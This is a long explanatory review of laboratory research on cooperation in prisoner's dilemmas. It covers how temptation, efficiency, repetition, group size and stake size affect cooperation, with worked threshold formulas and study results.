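Study 2 isn't necessarily evidence against the view that people respond to the gain from defecting relative to the gain from cooperating, because raising efficiency changes that ratio too. Between game 5 and game 1, g fell from 1.0 to 0.33 and cooperation rose from 47% to 61%. This counts as an effect of efficiency under Mengel's indices, but on the normalised measures both incentives to defect got weaker.

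Grouping the games by g shows how well this alternative works:

| g | Games | Students, all eight games | Online, all eight games | Online, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1, 2 | 47% | 60% | 63% |
| 1.00 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 36% | 46% | 52% |
| 3.00 | 7, 8 | 28% | 44% | 55% |

The fit is very good for the students. Games 3 and 4 have a g of 1 because T is high, and games 5 and 6 because P is high, yet cooperation in all four was between 33% and 38%. The seemingly separate effects of temptation and efficiency could be a single effect of the ratio between them.

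Study 2 supports this only in part. Cooperation fell by about 10 points when g rose from 0.33 to 1, and then stopped falling. Among the four games where g is 1, people also cooperated more when R − P was 300 tokens (56% on average) than when it was 100 (about 49%), so g alone can't explain the results. The normalised loss l is much lower in the two 300-token games, which might explain the gap.

Gächter and colleagues estimated the effects of g and l within each level of efficiency. In the high-efficiency games of Study 2, raising g from 0.33 to 1 lowered cooperation by about 5 or 6 points, an effect significant only at the 10% level. In the low-efficiency games, g had no detectable effect. l had no detectable effect in either group, but it varied only from 0.37 to 0.60 in the high-efficiency games, so the test there was weak. With efficiency fixed, the two ratios explain little of what people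 did in Study 2. The K-index, which is also a ratio, did predict cooperation in all three samples.

R is 500 in every game, so a high efficiency index always means a difference of exactly 300 tokens between R and P. The design therefore can't distinguish people who compare payoffs by percentage from people who compare them by subtraction. Because only P changes, the experiment shows what happens when mutual defection gets worse, not when mutual cooperation gets better. The advice to increase the benefits of cooperation rests more on Charness and colleagues, who raised R but couldn't separate efficiency from temptation.

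### What people expected the other player to do

Payoffs could affect cooperation directly or by changing what people expect from each other. In Study 1, higher temptation made both students and online workers think the other person was less likely to cooperate, and higher efficiency made them think cooperation was more likely. People who expected cooperation also cooperated more. Among the 32 participants who cooperated in exactly four of the eight games, the average estimate of the other person's likelihood of cooperating was 61% in the games where they cooperated and 46% in those where they defected.

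Gächter and colleagues estimated how much of each incentive's effect on cooperation passed through beliefs. Among students, a rise of 1 in the temptation index lowered beliefs by 0.147, and a rise of 1 in beliefs increased cooperation by 0.582. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.086, or 21% of the total effect of −0.408. Beliefs accounted for 37% of the effect of efficiency among students, 23% among the online workers in Study 1 and 15% in Study 2. Most of each effect therefore seems to be direct.

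These shares depend on the assumption that beliefs cause choices and not the reverse. Someone who has decided to defect might justify it by saying the other person would have defected too. Charness and colleagues' non-players had no choice of their own to justify, and they also expected more cooperation when R was higher. But their average guess rose by only 17 points between the lowest and highest R, compared with 25 points for players. People seem to anticipate how payoffs affect others, and players' guesses probably also reflect their own choices.

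Beliefs may also explain why risk matters so little, since most people who expect the other person to defect want to defect anyway. Alternatively, people may respond to risk in opposite directions. Gächter and colleagues describe experiments by Au, Ng and others in which risk-averse people cooperated more in less risky games and risk-seeking people cooperated more in riskier ones. The measure of risk in these experiments also changes with T and R, so they don't isolate the effect of risk. Still, an average effect near zero doesn't prove that nobody cares about being exploited.

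### Why would temptation need a comparison?

Gächter and colleagues' explanation is that a high T attracts more attention when people have also seen a lower one. Research on perception makes this plausible. Vlaev and Chater describe an experiment by Garner in which people picked the tone that sounded half as loud as a 90-decibel reference. Those who heard tones between 55 and 65 decibels chose about 60, and those who heard tones between 75 and 85 chose about 80, because they were judging each tone against the others. In *Context effects in games* (2007), Vlaev and Chater had people play very cooperative and very uncooperative prisoner's dilemmas, and the order of the games affected how often they cooperated. The same issue arises in Yamagishi and colleagues' study of absolute stakes, because the same people played for different amounts.

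But contrast can't be the full answer, since P changed between games just as visibly as T did. If comparison makes every payoff more noticeable, efficiency should also have had a larger effect in Study 1. Among online workers, its effect was, if anything, smaller. The same argument counts against the idea that participants reacted to whatever changed to please the experimenters. Gächter and colleagues suggest that temptation appeals to self-interest and affects choices only when people attend to it, while mutual cooperation is attractive for many reasons, including fairness, altruism and a sense of being on the same team. This is reasonable, but they offer it as speculation and did not design the experiments to test it.

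The studies may also differ because many people in Study 2 paid little attention to the payoffs. Participants in that study were 31 percentage points less likely to cooperate when cooperation was labeled B instead of A, about four times the effect of efficiency. In Study 1 the label made almost no difference. The computer assigned the labels at random, so they don't bias the comparison between games, but people who pick A regardless of the payoffs would weaken any measured effect of the payoffs. Even if about a third of participants did this, the temptation effect for online workers would shrink only from −0.51 to about −0.35, which is still outside Study 2's confidence interval, whose lower end is −0.25. Inattention could therefore explain some of the difference between the studies, but probably not all of it.

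The amount of money doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because the group with more money at stake on average responded less to temptation. In Study 1, raising T from 600 to 800 was worth $2 to the online workers, but the game had only a one in eight chance of counting, so the increase was worth 25 cents on average. In Study 2, the same increase was worth 80 cents, and the game always counted.

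Charness and colleagues' results make it harder to believe that temptation matters only when people can compare games. Each of their participants also saw just one game, yet cooperation rose by 37 points as R went from $3 to $6. The efficiency index rose by only 0.33, which would add about 6 points based on Study 2. The fall in temptation may explain much of the remaining increase. Alternatively, students playing for cash in a classroom may pay more attention than online workers, or raising R may encourage cooperation more than lowering P does. Running the eight games again in a classroom, with one game per person, could help test these explanations. So could analyzing only the first game each participant played in Study 1, although with about 40 people per game, only a large effect would be visible.

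The better design for predicting behaviour outside the laboratory depends on the situation. Two strangers who meet once see only one set of payoffs, as in Study 2. If a company has kept to an agreement for years and the profit from breaking it doubles, the company can compare the old temptation with the new one, much like the people who played all eight games.

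## How do payoff ratios work when the game is repeated?

In an indefinitely repeated game, cooperating can be worthwhile if δ, the chance of another round, is high enough. The required δ depends only on the normalised gain from defecting, g, and the normalised loss from being exploited, l. Experiments support this fairly well, but mostly among people who have already played several repeated games.

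### When a threat can sustain cooperation

The harshest punishment in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. A player using a strategy called Grim cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Suppose a player is certain that the opponent uses Grim. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare two plans, using normalised payoffs:

- Keep cooperating. The player earns 1 in every round, and the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so the expected total is 1/(1 − δ).
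- Defect straight away. The player earns 1 + g in the first round and 0 in every later round.

Cooperating is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g. Solving for δ gives the equilibrium threshold:

δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

Above this threshold, two players who both use Grim have no reason to change strategy. Below it, no threat can sustain cooperation in every round, because no punishment is harsher than Grim's.

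In the game with payoffs of 600, 500, 200 and 90, g is 0.33 and the threshold is 0.25. A defector gains 100 once and then loses 300 in every later round, so a 25% chance of another round can be enough to sustain cooperation. With payoffs of 800, 500, 400 and 40, g is 3 and the threshold is 0.75. A defector gains 300 once and loses only 100 in each later round, so the game must last at least four rounds on average to sustain cooperation.

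The loss from being exploited doesn't appear in this formula, because the player is certain that the opponent will start by cooperating.

### When cooperating is also the safer choice

Real players aren't certain what the opponent will do. A simple way to model this uncertainty is to suppose that the opponent either uses Grim or always defects. The table shows a player's expected payoff over the whole game.

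| Player's strategy | Opponent uses Grim | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1/(1 − δ) | −l |
| Always defect | 1 + g | 0 |

A Grim player who meets a defector loses l once and then defects too. If both types of opponent are equally likely, Grim is at least as good as always defecting when 1/(1 − δ) − l ≥ 1 + g. Solving for δ gives the risk-dominance threshold:

δ ≥ (g + l)/(1 + g + l)

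This threshold is about 0.41 for the 600/500/200/90 game and about 0.87 for the 800/500/400/40 game, which must therefore last 7.6 rounds on average.

The K-index equals 1/(1 + g + l), so the risk-dominance threshold is 1 − K. Cooperation is therefore the safer choice when K is at least as large as the chance that the game ends after any given round.

Multiplying every payoff by λ changes neither threshold, since both depend only on g and l. But if all payoffs are ten times larger, choosing the worse strategy costs ten times as much money, which might lead people to think harder or learn faster. Andres et al. (2026), in *Optimization Incentives, Learning, and Strategy Selection in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas*, registered an experiment that varies this cost while keeping the normalised game the same.

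### How much trust does cooperation need?

There's nothing special about even odds. If a player believes that the opponent uses Grim with probability p, cooperating pays when p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)l ≥ p(1 + g). Solving for p gives

p ≥ l/(δ/(1 − δ) − g + l)

Economists call this minimum the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, because at any lower p a player does better by defecting. It is 1 when δ is at the equilibrium threshold, one half at the risk-dominance threshold, and close to 0 when the game is very likely to continue. Below the equilibrium threshold, defecting is better whatever the player believes, so researchers set the size to 1.

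| T, R, P, S | g | l | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Belief needed if δ = 0.75 | Belief needed if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 500, 200, 90 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 12% | 4% |
| 800, 500, 200, 90 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 15% | 4% |
| 600, 500, 400, 180 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 52% | 22% |
| 800, 500, 400, 40 | 3.00 | 3.60 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 100% | 38% |

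The two middle games have the same g and therefore the same equilibrium threshold. But if δ is 0.75, a player needs to be only 15% confident that the opponent will cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile in one game, and 52% confident in the other.

The formula also shows why it's hard to say in general whether temptation or risk matters more. A small increase in l raises the belief needed by more than the same increase in g when that belief is below one half, and by less when it is above. Temptation should therefore matter most in games that are already unfavourable to cooperation. This could partly explain why Mengel found that temptation mattered most in finitely repeated games, since some of those are very short.

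### Do people cooperate when the theory says they can?

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 32 combinations of g, l and δ. Each person played a series of repeated games, called matches, usually with a new partner each time. The table shows how many people cooperated in the first round of a match.

| Value of δ | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
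|---|---|---|---|
| Below the equilibrium threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| At or above the equilibrium threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Below the risk-dominance threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| At or above the risk-dominance threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Cooperation was higher above both thresholds, and the gap more than doubled by the seventh match. The gap at the equilibrium threshold grew because people stopped cooperating in games where cooperation couldn't be sustained. The figures for the fifteenth match are less reliable, since only 1,030 people reached it.

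Some of the games below the thresholds were one-shot, so part of the difference could be due to repetition. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) avoids this problem by using only games with some chance of continuing. Across 161 laboratory sessions, people cooperated 10.5% of the time when δ was below the equilibrium threshold, 18.6% when it was between the two thresholds, and 53.6% when it was above the risk-dominance threshold. Most of the increase therefore comes when cooperation is the safer choice, rather than when it first becomes possible in equilibrium. This is a problem for economic models that assume players, such as firms fixing prices, will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

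Even risk dominance doesn't guarantee much cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette's data include two games with a δ of 0.875 in which cooperation was risk dominant. In one, g and l were both 0.33, so players needed only 5% confidence in the opponent, and 86% opened by cooperating in the seventh match. In the other, g was 0.5 and l was 3.5, so players needed 35% confidence, and only about a third opened by cooperating. Among games where cooperation was risk dominant, reducing the confidence needed by 10 percentage points raised opening cooperation by about 9 points in the seventh match.

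These calculations assume that people either play Grim or always defect, but they also apply to tit-for-tat, which many people play. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last choice, so it earns exactly what Grim would against a player who always defects or another tit-for-tat player. These three strategies made up most of those used in 15 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report strategies.

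The basin can also show when two experiments with the same payoff table aren't comparable. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) compares its results with an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler that used the same payoffs and δ. In the earlier experiment, however, players saw their partner's choice through a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, and the signal determined the payoffs. The paper points out that this makes the basin larger, which should reduce cooperation whoever the partner is.

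### Why experience matters so much

Dal Bó and Fréchette also estimated how g, l and δ separately affect opening cooperation. The table gives the approximate effects in percentage points.

| Change | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| g rises by 1 | −8 | −12 | −16 |
| l rises by 1 | −6 | −8 | −14 |
| δ rises by 0.1 | +2 | +5 | +9 |

All three effects get stronger with experience, but the effect of δ grows the most. This explains why early studies found that repetition made little difference. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan raised δ from 0.105 to 0.895, and cooperation increased by only 17 percentage points. Their participants played one match under each condition. For the same payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates predict an increase of 13 points in the first match and 61 points in the fifteenth.

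People seem to learn from earlier matches, even when they know their next partner will probably be someone else. Those whose last partner had opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next match. Players were also 6 points more likely to cooperate after a match of 15 rounds than after one of five. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partner to do and found that these expectations were mostly accurate, with some systematic errors.

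Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built a simple model of this learning, in which people become more likely to repeat their opening move if it led to a match with a high total payoff. In a game where g and l are both 2 and δ is 0.8, which is exactly at the risk-dominance threshold, the model predicts that 43% of people will cooperate in the opening round of their first match. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, a player's chance of cooperating in the opening round of the next match rises to 66%. If the player instead exploits a cooperator once and both then defect for four rounds, that chance falls to 31%.

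The test was to predict the average cooperation rate in each session without using any data from that session. Predictions based only on the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold had 63% less squared error than always predicting the overall average. The learning model reduced the error by 73%, about the same as the best machine-learning method, and it predicted cooperation better than machine learning in games unlike those used for fitting.

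This result is much better than that of the K-index, which explained 1.8% of the variance in Jin and colleagues' meta-analysis. This is probably partly because Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used very similar experiments, whereas the meta-analysis combined many kinds of games and procedures. They also took δ into account, and most of their participants had time to learn. They estimate that about 88% of the differences between games in the last match come from learning rather than directly from the payoffs and δ.

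Cooperation increased over a session when δ was more than 0.15 above the risk-dominance threshold, fell when δ was below the threshold, and stayed around 50% in between. With a δ of 0.75, cooperation should grow in the 600/500/200/90 game and decline in the 800/500/400/40 game. The intermediate games are hard to predict because a few early encounters can move a group toward either cooperation or defection. In the model's simulations of 10,000 matches of such games, 90% of the groups ended with between 0% and 79% cooperation. A single experiment with payoffs in this range is therefore weak evidence of how people usually play.

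### What if everyone knows when the game will end?

When players know which round is last, neither threshold applies, because theory predicts defection in every round. Embrey and colleagues still found that the basin of attraction predicts whether people start by cooperating. If the game lasts H rounds, two Grim players earn H each, and the belief needed for cooperation becomes l/(H − 1 + l − g), which is the earlier formula with the known length in place of the average length. The formula is only a rough guide, because a player could always do slightly better than Grim by defecting in the last round.

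Many researchers believed that people cooperate more in longer games because they can't reason backwards through so many rounds. Another possible explanation is that a longer game makes cooperation more valuable, while a Grim player can still be exploited only once. To separate these explanations, Embrey and colleagues used a difficult game with payoffs of 87, 51, 39 and 5, and an easy one with payoffs of 63, 51, 39 and 22. They chose the payoffs so that cooperating in the difficult game over eight rounds and in the easy game over four rounds would require the same confidence that the other player was playing Grim.

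| Game | Rounds | g | l | Belief needed | Opening cooperation, matches 1–15 | Opening cooperation, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Difficult | 8 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy | 4 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Easy | 8 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

In the first 15 matches, people cooperated equally often in the two games that required a belief of 41%. In later matches, they cooperated 12 percentage points more in the longer game. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but an experiment with only three sessions per version could easily have missed a modest effect of length. The payoffs clearly mattered, since people cooperated far more in the easy eight-round game than in the difficult eight-round game.

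Cooperation broke down from the end, as theory predicts, but very slowly. In the later matches, only 3% or 4% of people cooperated in the last round. In the easy eight-round game, the most common breakdown point came about one round earlier for every ten matches played. Embrey and colleagues then simulated longer play with a learning model fitted to each participant. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after a lot of experience. When the same simulated players faced the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 matches.

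Cooperation would not necessarily disappear eventually. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Cooperation mostly stabilised after the first week, sustained by about 40% of the participants, who never defected first even when this cost them money.

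### Why larger groups cooperate less

Adding players can make cooperation riskier even if the equilibrium threshold stays the same. Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested this in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (2025) with groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Each player's payoff depended on the share of the others who cooperated. In the basic game, everyone earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator earned 6. These payoffs were the same for every group size, so g and l were always 1 and the equilibrium threshold was 0.5.

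Under Grim, a single defector ends cooperation for the whole group. If each of the other players independently has an 80% chance of cooperating, a player in a pair has an 80% chance of lasting cooperation. In a group of nine, the chance that all eight others cooperate is only 17%. The risk-dominance threshold therefore rises from 0.67 for two players to 0.996 for nine.

Participants could change their choice at any moment, and matches lasted 60 seconds on average. The software updated every tenth of a second, giving a δ of 0.9983 per update. At this δ, cooperation was risk dominant for every group size, but the confidence a player needed that each of the others would cooperate rose from 0.2% in pairs to 45% in groups of nine. Cooperation fell steadily from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the session, unlike larger groups, which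 rarely reached full cooperation.

But people can't react within a tenth of a second. If they need about a second, δ is closer to 0.983, and cooperation is no longer risk dominant in groups of nine. The required beliefs also depend on treating players' choices as independent. If a player thought the others would either all cooperate or all defect, group size wouldn't change the confidence needed to cooperate in this game.

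Martínez-Martínez and Normann also compared temptation with risk. Raising T to 22, which doubles g, lowered cooperation by about 12 points on average, while lowering S to 2, which doubles l, reduced it by about 9. Cooperation was lower with the higher g in every group size. The basin calculation predicts that doubling l would have the larger effect, because the belief needed to justify cooperating was always below one half. But the two effects differ only slightly, and the prediction could reverse if players thought the game was less likely to continue than it was.

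In other sessions, participants used a slider to choose how much to cooperate. They cooperated much less than when they had only two options, even though one might expect a slider to help groups build trust gradually.

Talking seems to be much more effective. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated games in which more than two players had to coordinate. According to *Playing Against the Machine*, it found that letting four players chat before the game raised opening cooperation from near zero to almost 100%. Chat changed neither the payoffs nor the equilibrium threshold, so it probably worked mainly by changing what players expected of each other. Andres has proposed a different threshold for players who can talk beforehand. In experiments where this threshold predicted a different effect of a payoff change than both the equilibrium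 and risk-dominance thresholds did, people's behaviour matched the new threshold.

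## Does cooperation change when every payoff is multiplied by the same number?

Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged, so if only ratios matter, people should cooperate as often for $100 as for $1. In experiments, the result seems to depend on whether each person plays for several amounts or only one. Cooperation falls steeply as the amount rises when the same person plays for several, but researchers have mostly found little effect when each person plays for only one.

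### Why people cooperate determines what λ should do

A player who cares only about money will defect at any scale, even if they dislike risk. So the multiplier λ can matter only for people who sometimes cooperate, and theories differ on why they do.

A simple game makes the theories easier to compare. Two players each receive X yen and either keep it or give it to the other player, and the experimenter doubles any gift. A player who keeps the money and also receives a gift gets 3X, two givers get 2X each, two keepers get X each, and a lone giver gets nothing. T − R and P − S are both X, so giving costs X whatever the other player does. For every value of X, g and l are both 1 and K is one third.

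One reason to cooperate is a dislike of inequality. In a model by Fehr and Schmidt, players who end up ahead subtract β for each yen of their lead. Imagine a second mover, who chooses after seeing the first mover cooperate. Cooperating yields R and no inequality. Defecting yields T and a lead of T − S, so it is worth T − β(T − S). The second mover cooperates when

β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S)

*The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) uses this threshold to predict how second movers respond to different payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by λ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by λ, so the threshold stays the same. In the giving game, the threshold is one third. If β is 0.4 and X is 300, cooperating is worth 600 and defecting is worth 540. If X is 1,500, the values are 3,000 and 2,700. The gap is five times as large, but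 the player still cooperates. Players in the model also dislike being behind, and this dislike grows in proportion to the money too, so λ has no effect when both players choose at the same time either.

Cooperating might instead have a fixed moral value, m, such as the satisfaction of having done the right thing. A player then cooperates only when

m > λ × [p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)]

where p is the chance that the other player cooperates and the expression in square brackets is the expected cost of cooperating before the payoffs are scaled. In the giving game, this simplifies to m > X. Since m varies between people, fewer of them cooperate as X rises. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, describe two related theories from 1993. Rabin put an upper limit on how much players can value fairness but no limit on how much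 they value money, so money wins if the stakes are high enough. Telser argued that people buy less fairness when its price goes up, as they do with most goods.

Players may also make mistakes. A common model sets a selfish player's chance of cooperating at 1/(1 + e^(λc/σ)), where λ is the number multiplying every payoff, c is the cost of cooperating, and σ measures how noisy the player's choices are. The player chooses almost at random when stakes are tiny and nearly always defects when they are large. Smith and Walker proposed that this happens because careful thinking takes effort, and larger rewards make the effort worthwhile.

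The table shows what three kinds of second mover would do in the giving game after the first mover has cooperated.

| Second mover | X = 300 | X = 800 | X = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes inequality, β = 0.4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Fixed moral value, m = 500 yen | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Selfish but noisy, σ = 300 yen | Cooperates 27% of the time | 6% | 1% |

Noise alone can't raise cooperation above 50%, so a higher rate means some people prefer to cooperate. For those people, larger stakes should reduce mistaken defections and so increase cooperation. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had people play 64 sequential games with different payoffs to separate noise from concern for others. Even after accounting for noise, about two thirds of second movers placed a significantly positive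 weight on the other player's earnings.

### When the same person plays for different amounts

The giving game comes from *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016). In Study 1, 479 residents of the Tokyo suburbs, aged 20 to 59 and none of them students, played for 300, 800 and 1,500 yen (about $2.50, $6.70 and $12.50). Each person played nine games, each with a different partner. At each stake, they played once at the same time as their partner, once as first mover and once as second mover. Second movers decided in advance how they would respond if the first mover gave the money and if the first mover kept it.

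At 300 yen, 84.6% of players cooperated in the simultaneous game. In the sequential game, 90.8% of first movers cooperated, as did 81.8% of second movers whose partner had cooperated. All three rates fell steeply as the stake rose. When the first mover had defected, the stake made little difference because almost all second movers defected too.

In the simultaneous game, 74.6% of participants who defected at 1,500 yen, the highest stake, had cooperated at 300 yen. Because 84.6% of all participants cooperated at 300 yen, at least 39% must also have cooperated at 1,500 yen.

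Everyone played the stakes in rising order, so cooperation might have fallen because people got tired of being generous. But cooperation went back up to 91% when people went from the 1,500-yen simultaneous game to the 300-yen game as first mover, which a general decline over time can't explain.

In Study 2, which used smaller sums and a random order, 162 Japanese students played 30 simultaneous games with changing partners and no feedback, ten each for 100, 200 and 400 yen (roughly $0.80 to $3.30). They cooperated 45% of the time on average, and again much less often at higher stakes. In *Homo-silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) tried to replicate this study with language models and also tested the difference between 100 and 400 yen in the human data. Their test statistic implies a drop in cooperation of about 40 percentage points, assuming they counted all 1,620 choices at each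 stake.

People seem to have judged each stake against the others they saw. Most people cooperated for 300 yen in Study 1, where it was the lowest stake, but in Study 2 people cooperated least for 400 yen, which was the highest. The students in Study 2 were younger, though, and younger people tend to cooperate less. The 48 participants in Study 1 who were under 25 are a fairer comparison. They cooperated 47% of the time, about as often as the students, even though their average stake was almost four times as large (867 yen compared with 233).

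This result is evidence against the theory that cooperating has a fixed moral value in yen. Under that theory, the students should have cooperated much more often than the young residents, because cooperating cost them much less. But one of the groups had only 48 people, so the students' true rate could still be up to about 9 points higher.

### Does comparison raise cooperation or lower it?

In Study 3, 434 of the residents from Study 1 played a single game, in which each received 1,000 yen and chose how much to give, in steps of 100. They gave 32% on average. Cooperation in Study 1 was much higher than this at 300 and 800 yen, and fairly close to it at 1,500. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that seeing several stakes makes people more cooperative when the stake is low, rather than less cooperative when it is high.

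The table shows how often two groups from Study 3 had cooperated in Study 1.

| Choice in Study 3 | People | At 300 yen | At 800 yen | At 1,500 yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all 1,000 yen | 40 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Gave nothing | 151 | 71.5% | 49.0% | 24.5% |

The stake hardly affected the most generous people, but those who gave nothing in Study 3 cooperated almost three times as often for 300 yen as for 1,500. Choices in Study 3 also correlated more strongly with choices at 1,500 yen (0.49) than at 300 yen (0.29). This fits the idea that people treated the highest stake like an ordinary game and the lowest as a special case.

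Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison between the studies. People could give part of the money in Study 3 but had to give all or nothing in Study 1. Someone who would give 400 yen out of 1,000 might choose either option when forced to pick. An average gift of 32% therefore doesn't mean that 32% of people would have cooperated in the all-or-nothing version. A better test would have assigned some people to play that version once for 300 yen and others to play it once for 1,500.

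### Moral bargain hunting

Yamagishi and colleagues call people who cooperate only when it is cheap "moral bargain hunters". In their explanation, many people want to see themselves as good, and cooperating lets them do so. Someone who sees three stakes has what they call a "price list", and can cooperate when the stake is 300 yen, feel good about it, and keep the money when the stake is 1,500 yen.

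A person who sees only one stake has nothing to compare it with. Defecting for a larger sum then brings more money but also more guilt, and the two may roughly cancel out. In the earlier formula, m grows with the stake when people see one stake, but not when they can choose among several. This would explain why the amount mattered so much here and so little in earlier studies, most of which gave each person a single stake.

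A competing explanation is that people try cooperating when the stake is small because they lose little if they are exploited. They may also expect others to be more cooperative when little is at stake.

The second movers' choices are evidence against this. They were responding to a partner who had already cooperated, so they couldn't be exploited and didn't have to guess what the partner would do. Yet about 60% of those who defected at 1,500 yen had cooperated at 300 yen. This is also hard to reconcile with the model of inequality aversion, in which cooperating requires a β of at least one third at every stake, so nobody should have switched.

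Caution may still have contributed to the fall in cooperation when people didn't know their partner's choice. The published percentages imply that second movers' cooperation fell by at most 27 points between the lowest and highest stake. In the simultaneous game it could have fallen by as much as 45 points, and the statistical evidence for a fall was stronger. Moral bargain hunting might therefore explain only some of the fall in that game.

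More generally, people who see three stakes in a row may realise that the experimenter is studying their generosity. Yamagishi and colleagues accept that this may have made participants think more about how moral they looked. They argue that this would make the result artificial only if people don't care about being moral in everyday life. Their explanation predicts that people who care more about their self-image respond more to the stakes, but they have no direct evidence of this.

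They also expect moral bargain hunting to have limits. If the choice were between paying a little to save a mouse and paying a lot to save a person, they doubt that many people would save the mouse and feel they had done enough.

These results resemble those of the eight-game experiments, where temptation had a clear effect only when people could compare games. Which results are the better guide to behaviour outside the laboratory again depends on whether people there face a range of stakes or only one.

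### Money or numbers?

Stating payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies the numbers in a game by 100 without changing the amount of money. Furlong and Opfer (2009) reported in *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation* that this change alone increased cooperation. In their first experiment, 48 students played 80 rounds with payoffs of either 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars or 500, 300, 100 and 0 cents. Cooperation was below 10% with dollars and around 30% with cents.

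A second experiment varied the number used to express the payoff separately from its monetary value. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 cents to 300 cents increased cooperation, but raising it to $3, the same amount, did not. According to Ohio State University's press release *Study* (2009), players also cooperated about as often for 300 cents as for $300.

Furlong and Opfer's explanation is that the brain represents numbers on a logarithmic scale. They compared R and T by dividing their logarithms, which gives ln 3/ln 5 = 0.68 in dollars and ln 300/ln 500 = 0.92 in cents. The ratio is closer to 1 in cents, so defecting should look less attractive.

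This argument depends on dividing the logarithms. The distance between two numbers would be a more natural comparison on a logarithmic scale, and it doesn't change when both are multiplied by 100: ln 5 − ln 3 and ln 500 − ln 300 are both 0.51. Kagel and Schley (2013), in *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, point out another problem. If players compare R with P in the same way, mutual cooperation also looks less attractive relative to mutual defection when the payoffs are in cents, which should reduce cooperation.

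Kagel and Schley tried to replicate Furlong and Opfer's result. Furlong and Opfer's participants had played for pretend money against opponents who followed tit-for-tat. In Kagel and Schley's first study, 114 people played each other for real money in indefinitely repeated games with a δ of 0.75. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10.5 cents a round, shown as either 3 points worth 3.5 cents each or 300 points worth 0.035 cents each. Cooperation was 58% with the large numbers and 65% with the small ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant and went in the opposite direction from Furlong and Opfer's.

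Their second study used the original software and procedures. Cooperation was 64% with large numbers and 56% with small ones among paid participants, and 42% and 33% among unpaid participants. Neither difference was significant, but both were in the direction Furlong and Opfer found. With only about 25 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The numbers may matter in some settings, such as unpaid games against a computer, but the first study makes a 20-point increase unlikely when people play each other for money.

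From these results, Kagel and Schley conclude that multiplying payoffs doesn't seem to affect behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Their data don't fully support this, because they multiplied the numbers by 100 but kept the money the same. Dal Bó and Fréchette's analysis of 15 papers provides better evidence about money, and it found that the scale of the payoffs had no significant effect on opening moves. Messé (1971) also found that the reward level had no significant effect in a repeated game, although recruiting people to play for money rather than research credit did increase cooperation.

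### When each person sees only one stake

The evidence is more mixed outside repeated games, and much of it comes from games that aren't prisoner's dilemmas. Polachek and colleagues mention a 1968 experiment by Aranoff and Tedeschi in which 216 people defected more often when the stakes were larger, but don't give the payoffs, so it isn't clear whether the ratios stayed the same.

In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Clark and Sefton (2001) found that second movers returned cooperation less often when doing so cost them more. Yamagishi and colleagues appear to cite this as an effect of larger stakes, but Gächter and colleagues explain that the drop in conditional cooperation came from doubling T alone. That change raised the gain from defecting relative to the other payoffs, and it also meant that mutual cooperation no longer gave the pair the highest total. The drop is therefore evidence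 about temptation rather than about λ.

In *Unrewarded Cooperation*, Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025) doubled every payoff in a different game. Seven players each chose between a safe option that always paid £1 and a cooperative option that paid £1 if at least four people chose it and nothing otherwise. This wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody could gain by exploiting cooperators. Raising the £1 payoffs to £2 reduced cooperation from 70% to 44%, although the standard model of concern for others predicts no change.

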